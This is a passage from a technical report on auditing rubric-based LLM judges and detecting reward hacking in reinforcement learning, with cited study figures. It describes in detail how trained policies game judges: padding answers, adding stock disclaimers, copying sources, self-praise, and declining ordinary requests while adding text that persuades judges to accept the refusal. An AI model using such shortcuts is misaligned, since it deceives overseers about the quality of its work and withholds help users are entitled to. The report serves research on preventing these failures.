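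The overall agreement rate can be misleading. If nine answers in ten meet a point, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 90% of the time, yet its κ, which corrects for chance, is 0. *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training medical agents, compared 264 of its judge's verdicts with checks by a program. The two agreed 76.1% of the time, but κ was 0.40, and six of the disagreements concerned safety-critical points. Not every disagreement was an error by the judge, because some points concerned what the agent had attempted, while a simple program would check only whether the attempt had succeeded.

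*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) audited 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found 90.9% agreement with people, weighted by the importance of the points. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness, specificity and clarity. The total scores agreed with people's choice in 48 of 50 pairs of answers, so most of the errors did not change which answer won.

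If human labelling is too expensive, stronger models can supply the labels. Zhang and colleagues used the majority verdict of three models, and reversed the labels for points about faults so that a positive label always meant a better reward. Without that reversal, a judge that overlooks faults would look strict when it is lenient. Models are least dependable on the cases where they disagree. Leung and colleagues found that no single model reliably matched the human decision on those cases, so human labels are most useful there. Anyone who oversamples disputed cases must down-weight them when estimating α and β for the whole sample.

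### Repeatability and the *Thomson* screen

The next step is to judge the same answers again with the same prompt and settings. Response caching has to be off, or the system may return the old verdict.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) judged ten answers ten times each, and the verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time. Rankings can still be unstable when agreement is this high, as they were for Yazdani and colleagues. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* therefore also counted the tasks on which all four code changes kept the same order in every pair of runs. Its judge was more repeatable without reasoning than with a medium amount, but the comparison did not measure accuracy, and repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing a setting.

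*RAR^2* uses repeated verdicts to remove unreliable points. It compares how much a point's verdicts differ between answers with how much they vary when the judge scores the same answer again, so a noisy point can stay if it separates the answers strongly enough. Two experts then labelled a sample of verdicts as "pass", "fail" or "drop", where "drop" meant that the point should not count for that answer. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, cases where one side said "pass" and the other "fail" fell from 27.8% of the sample to 1.8%. Some of that decrease is due to the third label, because doubtful cases could be labelled "drop" instead of "pass" or "fail".

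*Thomson*, which Thomson Reuters published in August 2026, applies a similar test to the total reward. It takes P prompts with N answers each and has the judge score every answer J times. For one answer with scores r₁ to r_J and mean r̄, the variance between repeated scores is

s² = Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (J − 1)

An answer that scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 in three calls has an s² of 0.013. The average of s² over all P × N answers is the noise variance, E.

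Training usually judges each answer only once, so the screen also estimates how far the rewards in a group would spread after a single call. It imagines drawing one of the J scores at random for each answer and works out the expected variance within the group:

T = average over prompts of [ (J − 1)/J × mean(s²) + variance of the answers' mean scores ]

The variance of the mean scores divides by N − 1. T contains both real differences and noise, so the stable part is T − E, and the ratio of stable variance to noise is

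R = (T − E) / E = T/E − 1

*Thomson* calls this quantity SNR², so its signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the square root of R. If a judge gives scores at random, T and E are equal on average and R is 0, however many calls the test uses. Averaging the J scores and measuring the spread of the averages instead would make such a judge look slightly useful, because the averages still contain some noise.

The rewards of the four original answers about ice have a variance of 0.05. Suppose that T is also 0.05 across a large sample.

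| Noise variance E | Stable part T − E | Ratio R | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If a list has five equally weighted points with independent errors, a noise variance of 0.01 means that each verdict differs from the judge's usual one about 5% of the time, and a variance of 0.04 means that it differs about 28% of the time. The rewards have the same spread in both cases, so a single pass would not reveal the difference.

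*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for how often an answer's advantage keeps the right sign under noise of a given size. In a group of eight, the chance for an answer one standard deviation from the mean is 98% at a ratio of 4, 86% at 1 and 70% at 0.25, compared with 50% for guessing. Many answers are closer to the mean. For one as close as B, at 0.45 standard deviations, the chance is 83% at a ratio of 4 and 59% at 0.25. These are best cases, because the formula assumes independent, normally distributed errors. The paper notes that training can be unstable even at ratios that should be sufficient under this theory.

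*Thomson* uses the ratio as a quick first filter when its developers change the judge model, the grading prompt, the amount of reasoning or the number of points per call. They reject set-ups dominated by noise but don't try to maximise the ratio. The report doesn't list which rewards passed or failed. It also gives no cut-off or values for P, N or J, so anyone who copies the filter has to choose them. A ratio below 1 means that noise exceeds the stable differences, so 1 is a reasonable initial cut-off.

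The average can also hide differences between prompts. If half the prompts have a stable variance of 0.08 and the other half have none, a noise variance of 0.01 still gives an overall ratio of 4. But the policy would learn only from noise on the prompts with no stable variance, so it helps to check the ratio for each type of task.

The developers found the ratio "an imperfect diagnostic" but say it predicted whether a reward would rise during training. They publish no figures for this, and a rising reward doesn't prove that the answers improved. *Thomson* warns that the screen "neither establishes calibration nor replaces" checks by experts and in training. Calibration here means that differences in score match differences in quality as experts see them.

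### Judges that are consistent but wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on comparisons between two answers, using about 541,000 judgements. It measured repeatability on a scale where 1 is perfect, and position bias as how far the judge's rate of choosing the answer in one position was from 50%. Of the 16 judges that took both tests, Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992, but also the worst position bias, 0.192, which means it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the right choice is objective, its κ was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

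A judge can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench, which uses people's preferences between chat answers, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both kinds of task, reporting κ, swapping the order of the answers, and repeating each judgement at least three times. If repeatability is above 0.95, they advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

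A judge that scores one answer at a time can't favor an answer for its position, but it can have other stable biases. The equivalent test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the points or the amount of padding, and see whether the verdict changes. Evidence on padding is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and preference in any of their judges. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The padding test is probably more relevant to training than the length correlation, because a policy can learn to pad its answers.

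*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* gives the judge two identical answers, so any preference must be false. The paper also tests the judge on answers that differ, because a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the first test.

More votes from the same judge reduce random noise but don't correct a stable error. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 judges' errors on a set of deliberately misleading comparisons had a correlation of at least 0.94 across repeated votes. One vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five was right 48.2%.

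### Deleting the evidence

A judge can also pass a point because the answer discusses the right subject, even though the required fact or action is missing. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls this vacuous credit. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule depends on the region. One point requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the point.

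To measure the problem, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each answer. In the first, it deleted everything that could satisfy the point and left the general statements. In the second, it deleted general statements and left the required content. The original judges then scored the edited answers. A perfect judge would withdraw all the credit from the first version and none from the second.

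| Judge | Credit kept without the required content | Credit kept without general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If we treat these figures as error rates, GPT-4o-mini has an α of 82.0% and a β of 6.9%, so its shrinkage factor, 1 − α − β, is only 0.11, compared with 0.25 for GPT-5.4-mini. These edited answers are harder to judge than ordinary failures because they still discuss the subject, and GPT-5.5 may not have removed all the evidence. But a policy can easily learn to write answers like these.

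One such mistake can reverse the direction of training for an answer. In the original ice group, C has a reward of 0.6 and an advantage of −0.45. Suppose C mentions buoyancy but not displaced water, and the judge wrongly passes it on point 4. Its reward becomes 0.8 and its advantage +0.23, so training now makes C more likely. The advantage of B, which does explain displacement, drops from +0.45 to +0.23. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each judge and found that the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

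In their correction, the judge gives each point three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The point's final score is the lowest of the three. If satisfaction is 0.9 but the content is absent, the point scores 0. A wrong number might get 1 for presence but 0 for satisfaction, so it would also score 0. Unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer also cap the whole reward.

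The full method also rewrites points, changes their weights and rewards answers from which a small model can recover the facts. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 13.02 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, against 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.22, about half of that gain. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without these checks, scored higher than the full method, at 13.28. On PubMedQA, which has yes, no or maybe answers to biomedical questions, the full method beat ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models, though where the gain was largest, DAPO, another GRPO variant, achieved most of it too. Each result comes from one training run. Fan and Yoon don't report rerunning the deletion test with the three scores, so it isn't clear how much vacuous credit the correction removes.

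The test is useful even without the correction. It takes a few passed answers per point and a person or strong model to edit them. If the judge still gives credit after the edit, the point's wording is the first thing to check. "Considers the patient's location" encourages vacuous credit, whereas "asks where the patient lives" names an action the judge can look for.

### Do better answers get higher totals?

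The last step compares the total scores with an independent measure of quality, such as a final result that a program can check. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, correct attempts met 74.2% of the desirable points and incorrect ones met 24.7%. The judge found listed mistakes 2.5% of the time in correct attempts and 24.2% in incorrect ones. The gap was smaller in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), where agents that reached the right result averaged 72.2% on their lists and those that failed still averaged 45.8%.

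Both comparisons mix different tasks, so a list could look good because easy tasks produce both high scores and correct results. The test should compare answers to the same prompt, as GRPO does. People choose the better of two answers without seeing the list, and the auditor counts how often the list's total scores agree with their choices, disagree or tie. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

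Counting how often people chose the longer answer shows whether the list predicts their choices better than length does. If it doesn't, the list may add little. If every point passes the earlier checks but the totals still put answers in the wrong order, the weights are probably wrong or an important point is missing. The people who compared the answers can explain why they chose as they did.

The audit must be repeated whenever the judge changes, even if the new judge is an upgrade. Yang and colleagues made nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases on pairs of answers and found no significant improvement in any of them.

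### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer gets the same verdict on a point | The point is trivial or too hard, or the judge passes everything | Read some verdicts, then narrow or drop the point; keep it if it guards against a serious fault |
| Two points almost always get the same verdict | They check the same thing | Try to write an answer that meets only one; merge them or divide the weight |
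| Worse answers meet a point more often | The sign is wrong, or the point rewards padding | Check the sign and reword or remove the point |
| Agreement with people is high but κ is low | Most answers pass, and the judge misses the failures | Label more failing answers and measure α; make the instruction stricter |
| People disagree about a point | The wording is vague | Define the disputed term or drop the point |
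| Verdicts change when the judge repeats them | The point is ambiguous, or the judge is too weak | Reword the point first, then try a stronger judge or average several calls |
| Verdicts are stable but people disagree with them | The judge has a consistent bias | Change the wording or the judge; extra votes from the same judge won't help |
| Verdicts are fairly stable but the ratio R is below 1 | The answers differ too little on these points | Add points that separate them, or choose prompts with more varied answers |
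| Credit survives when the evidence is deleted | The point names a subject instead of a fact or action | State what the answer must contain, and have the judge check separately that it is there |
| Totals rise with length whatever the quality | Long answers meet more minor points, or the judge favours length | Compare answers of similar length, remove minor points and test the judge with padding |
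| Individual points work but totals rank answers wrongly | A point is missing, or the weights are wrong | Ask people why they preferred the better answer, then add a point or change the weights |
| Verdicts are missing or unreadable | The output format or the software is at fault | Log every failure and fix the format; don't fill gaps with a default verdict |

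## How training exploits faulty points

The tests in the previous section use answers that the policy wrote before training, but training changes how it writes. A judge that wrongly passes a rare kind of answer will look accurate at first, but its error rate will rise as the policy learns to write more such answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how large this rise can be.

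### A weak judge and a strong one

The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with machine-written lists of points from *RubricHub*. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which was not used in training, then graded the answers against the same points. The panel's reward credits a point only if all three models judge that the answer meets it.

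On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini's reported false-positive rate in science was 19.8%, but this is a share of all verdicts, so it understates α, the share of failing answers that the judge passes. The untrained policy earned about 30% of the available credit in science by the panel's count. If about 70% of the verdicts should therefore have been "no", α was roughly 28%. The same conversion gives about 8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

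The paper's main measure is the exploitation rate, which is the share of new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject. The researchers measured it every 25 training steps, and a credit was new if the training judge had not given it at the previous check. If the policy gains ten equally weighted points and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that even one panel model accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the figures are conservative.

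| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate can rise simply because real improvements become rare, since an unreliable judge wrongly gives some new credits at every check. The total scores show that this doesn't fully explain the rise. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the training reward kept climbing, but the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, the same policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277. This was still well above its starting score of 0.214, so training with the weak judge helped overall, but the second half brought no further gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, the policy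 reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem when trained with the weak judge. In medicine, their exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have predicted this difference between the judges. Tested against about 3,200 expert verdicts each in medicine and science, GPT-4o-mini had F1 scores, averaged over passes and fails, of 76.3 and 74.5, and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2 and 80.1. Many developers would accept a gap of four to six points for a much cheaper judge. But the experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained against either judge. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave during training and the panel rejected may have been correct.

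A stronger judge is therefore a tested remedy for this failure, though only a partial one. Each configuration had a single training run.

### Which mistakes pay

The four runs produced 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence for each credit describing why it had happened, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into types. The examples in the table are invented and use points about ice.

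| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compound point met only in part | 36.0% | The point requires expansion and lower density, and the answer gives only expansion |
| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | The point requires expansion, and the answer says only that pipes burst in winter |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | The point requires the open lattice, and the answer says that hydrogen bonds matter in water |

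Nearly all the compound cases involved a missing part, such as one of two required facts. Answers that gave fewer items than required made up only about 3% of the total. Cases of the second type split almost evenly between claims the judge had inferred and claims that were present but lacked a required reason or qualification. Most of the loose matches shared only a topic with the point.

GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. As the policy learned, it received more credit through the same kinds of mistake that the judge had been making from the start, so an audit before training can find them.

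All three types support this report's earlier advice to split compound points where the parts matter separately, require an explicit statement, and name the fact instead of the topic. An instruction to the judge is a poor substitute for this wording. The grading prompt told both judges to fail a point if any part of it was unmet, but partly met points were still the largest group. Both judges graded the whole list in one call, but that probably wasn't the main cause, since grading medical points one at a time changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

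No run compared split points with unsplit ones, so this evidence doesn't prove that splitting points reduces reward hacking. The 36% figure also doesn't show that compound points are riskier than others. If 36% of the points on the lists were compound, they would account for only their proportional share of the wrong credits. Splitting wouldn't address the other two types.

A policy can also earn credit by claiming that its answer satisfies the list of points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that made such claims increasingly often, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. At step 600, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups. To measure how much these claims inflated the scores, the researchers regraded the suspect answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each point about content. Fan and Yoon's evidence checks, described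 in the previous section, add a similar requirement to the training reward, with modest gains.

### When the judge is right and the list is incomplete

Better verdicts don't help with a fault that no point mentions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looked for such faults by comparing answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the lists, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

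| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A likely explanation is how the lists were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. A writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but can't list every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or beside the point. The next table shows the share of available credit the policy earned on each kind of point before and after training.

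| Kind of point | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The two largest gains were on points that require a disclaimer or the mention of a topic, which take the least knowledge to meet. A stock sentence about seeing a doctor satisfies most disclaimer points, and a phrase is enough to mention a topic. Points requiring specific facts carried half the weight but gained only about a third as much as disclaimer points.

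Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more of the "contains something" points tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such link. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more. The paper doesn't present these correlations as proof of a cause.

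The size of the preference for the original model should also be treated with some caution. The prompt for judging without a list instructed the models to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one. This standard is reasonable but not neutral, and no people compared these answers.

On HealthBench prompts, judges without lists marked the trained policy down by only 0.24 overall, compared with 1.02 on the prompts above. A simple explanation is that the policy's answers grew less on HealthBench prompts, by a factor of 1.7 instead of nearly 3. The paper connects the weaker effect with HealthBench's more balanced lists, in which 22.5% of the weight concerns errors and things to avoid. Those lists can't explain the ratings, because the policy had trained on the *RubricHub* lists in both cases and these judges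 saw no list.

Using the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the damage. In a comparison graded by GPT-5.4, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. The paper suggests changing the weights, adding points about specific faults or updating the list during training, but it tests none of these. HealthBench is a poor test of penalties because three quarters of the weight in its points is for things an answer should contain. *RubricHub*'s experiment, in which removing penalties raised the HealthBench score, is therefore weak evidence against adding them.

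Rao and Callison-Burch report a different pattern from a much smaller run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts from AdvancedIF with expert-written lists, using Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, which cost about $12 in total. Points about style, phrasing and format gained most, while some points about content and facts stayed unmet. They sorted the points by keyword and measured each checkpoint on only four answer groups, so the pattern is tentative.

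The medical policy gained little on style and a great deal on disclaimers, so the kind of point that improved first differed between the two runs. Both results are consistent with a policy improving first on the points that are easiest for it to meet. Improving on easy points first isn't always hacking, since AdvancedIF users do ask for particular formats. It needn't cause padding either, as answers on the validation prompts were a third shorter at the best checkpoint than before training.

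### How soon a policy finds a shortcut

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases the judge has, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building known biases into the reward. Their training reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They recorded the ordinary score separately, which showed whether the answers were really improving.

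They tried each feature on a medical dataset and an instruction-following dataset, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run.

Hacking tended to begin sooner when the feature was already more common in successful answers. Wang and colleagues measured this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. On the instruction-following data, hacking began at step 116 for the chosen words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). This is probably because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that contributed nothing to its success.

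Six runs are too few to establish a rule, and the bonus was large, since an ordinary score above 0.5 counted as success. But the audit in the previous section provides the data for a similar check. If headings or confident closing sentences are more common in the high-scoring answers, they are the first things to watch during training.

Training with no planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The policy scored 44.4 with the bonus for certain words, 43.2 with the bonus for blessings and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Self-praise did the most harm, although it was not the quickest shortcut to appear. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares two answers, the policies trained with the word and blessing bonuses scored about the same as the one trained without a planted bias. A benchmark that relies on another model's preferences can therefore fail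 to show the loss.

### Judges that reason

If judging errors cause the problem, a judge that reasons before it decides should help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using overall ratings from 0 to 9. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models, some with reasoning and some without, to reproduce its ratings. They then trained policies with these smaller judges and had GPT-OSS-120B rate the policies' outputs.

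Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually received the top rating from their own judge, while their ratings from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and a penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it.

Giving the judge a list of points didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge a list for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B. Without special training, the list raised the judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 41.7 to 60.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. After the judge was trained, the list raised agreement only from 87.8 to 89.7, and policies trained with this judge still hacked the reward. However, the judge used the list to give one overall rating, so the experiment doesn't test separate verdicts on each point.

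GPT-OSS-120B's ratings of the policies trained with reasoning judges kept rising, especially fast after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had consistently declined ordinary requests and added text that led judges to accept the refusal as correct. GPT-OSS-120B still accepted such answers after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times, including to add rules against this behaviour.

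This policy's answers also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. High marks from an independent judge are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and a panel of three judges could in principle be fooled too.

Agreement before training didn't predict any of this. The 4-billion-parameter judge behind the policy that fooled GPT-4.1 had learned partly from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning and had an agreement of 85.9. A judge of the same size that hadn't seen this reasoning scored 85.1, and its policies hacked in the ordinary way, earning high ratings only from their own judge. The 14-billion-parameter judge with lists had the highest agreement of the three and did no better.

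Adding more judges doesn't always solve the problem. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and a jury of judges doesn't remove the effect. Filtering out points with unstable verdicts, as *RAR^2* does, leaves stable errors like these in place. The easiest safeguard is to have someone read a few dozen answers at regular intervals; ten of the Llama policy's late answers would have been enough to convince any reader to stop the run.

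### Copying as a way to be accurate

A natural reward for systems that answer questions from retrieved passages is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. It applies a single evaluation point, "the sources support this sentence", to every sentence. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that a policy can meet this point by copying from the passages.

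A copied sentence is nearly always supported. In one human-labeled dataset, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported by the sources, compared with 1.9% of those they copied. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 70% would raise an answer's expected reward from 91.9% to 95.0% without making the model's own writing more accurate.

The model learned this shortcut and others during training. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the set of ambiguous questions mentioned earlier. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts when given the question but no passages. The last column shows how often answers contained the expected short answers.

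| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO, penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

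Each penalty stopped the increase in copying, but the policy raised its reward another way. With the copying penalty, the policy declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions and gave fewer expected answers than with no penalty. Adding a penalty point to a list could easily have the same result, because it removes one shortcut and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it assigns one advantage to each whole answer. Among the sentences whose likelihood it changed, it reinforced copied ones almost as often (72.0%) as those the model had written itself with support from the passages (75.5%).

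The remedy that worked scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets credit only if the model wrote it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. The method then compares each sentence's credit with that of all the sentences in the answer group, instead of comparing whole answers. In one example, an answer had a copied sentence, an empty one and a supported one. Ordinary GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, while the new method gave the supported sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0. The new method needs one more call to the checker for each sentence the model wrote itself.

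Pham and colleagues tested four models on five sets of questions. At the median, their method cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%. None of the 20 combinations of model and question set showed the shortcuts in the table. Two model judges rated the resulting answers about as good overall as the untrained models' answers, and preferred none of the other trained versions to the originals. The rule has a drawback where exact wording matters, because a necessary quotation from a statute would earn no reward.

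### When to stop

A training run that goes wrong late can still produce a good model if the developer keeps an earlier checkpoint. The training judge's score often keeps rising after the model gets worse, so it is not a reliable way to choose that checkpoint. A panel of frontier models can identify the best one, but it needs three verdicts on every point at every check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge.

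The idea is to compare how the policy writes on its own with how it writes when it can see the list. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the list in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each of those answers with the list and without it:

Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt and list)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If ℓ is −0.9 without the list and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the list what it would write with it. If the policy learns to exploit the judge instead, the gap stops closing or widens again.

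In all four main runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and the two measures had a correlation of at least 0.91. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end in every run. In medical runs with the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The researchers also confirmed that the answers written with the list stayed equally good throughout, so a drop in that standard did not cause the gap to close.

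The gap works better as a measurement than as a training objective. When Zhu and colleagues trained a policy to write without the list as it would with it, its average score fell below the untrained model's. The gap also can't show that a list is incomplete. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, yet judges without the list preferred the original model to that checkpoint. To find that kind of failure, people, or models without the list, have to compare the new answers with the old ones.

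Some declines are easier to notice because they appear in the training judge's own scores. In Rao and Callison-Burch's run, that judge's score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45, so testing every five steps was enough to find the peak. It is less certain that the policy was really better at that peak. When a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new answers from the starting model and the step-25 model, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant.

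## Replacing points as the model improves

Stopping at the best checkpoint saves a good model but ends its training. Training for longer requires updating the list of points, because the policy learns to meet the existing points and starts making mistakes that none of them cover.

### How a list wears out

Suppose the original five-point ice list has equal weights and, after some training, all four answers meet points 1 to 4, but only one adds that about nine tenths of the ice lies below the surface. The rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, giving advantages of +1.73 for the first answer and −0.58 for the rest. The whole update now depends on the iceberg fact, which explains nothing. Once every answer includes it, all four score 1.0 and the policy learns nothing more from the prompt.

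The four answers may still differ in quality. Suppose two of them are now longer and add that most solids float on their own liquid. This is false, since water is unusual in this respect, but no existing point penalizes it because the early one-sentence answers never made the claim. Adding a point with a weight of −1 for the false claim would change the rewards to 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.8, and the advantages to +1, +1, −1 and −1. Updating the difficulty estimates of the old points, as RRT does, couldn't separate the answers, because the verdicts on those points no longer differ.

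A list can also be too hard at the start of training. *EvoRubrics* (2026) notes that strict points can give a weak policy uniformly low scores, which provide as little training signal as uniformly high ones.

### Comparing current answers with earlier ones

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds points before every update. For each prompt, the method pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, either the original model or the policy from the previous step. The model o3-mini lists the differences that the existing points don't cover and turns them into weighted points. After it removes duplicates, about eight new points remain. The human-written points always stay, but the new ones apply only to that step, so the process starts again from the human-written list the next time the prompt comes up.

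The paper gives a mathematical reason for adding points. If the list leaves out some of the criteria that matter, the resulting error in the policy's update is at most

√E[‖∇ log π‖²] × Σ |weights of the missing points|

where ∇ log π is the direction that makes an answer more likely. Adding a missing point lowers this limit, but only if the point really belongs to the standard. The paper's own example shows how that can go wrong. Two answers explain that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, and one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues treat the addition as a merit that the list overlooks, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky.

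The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 1,500 general prompts with an average of 10.4 human-written points each. The first column of scores comes from grading answers to held-out prompts against human-written points, and the other columns are win rates on public benchmarks.

| Points used in training | Held-out points | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
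| No training | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human list | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus points from single answers by the original model | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
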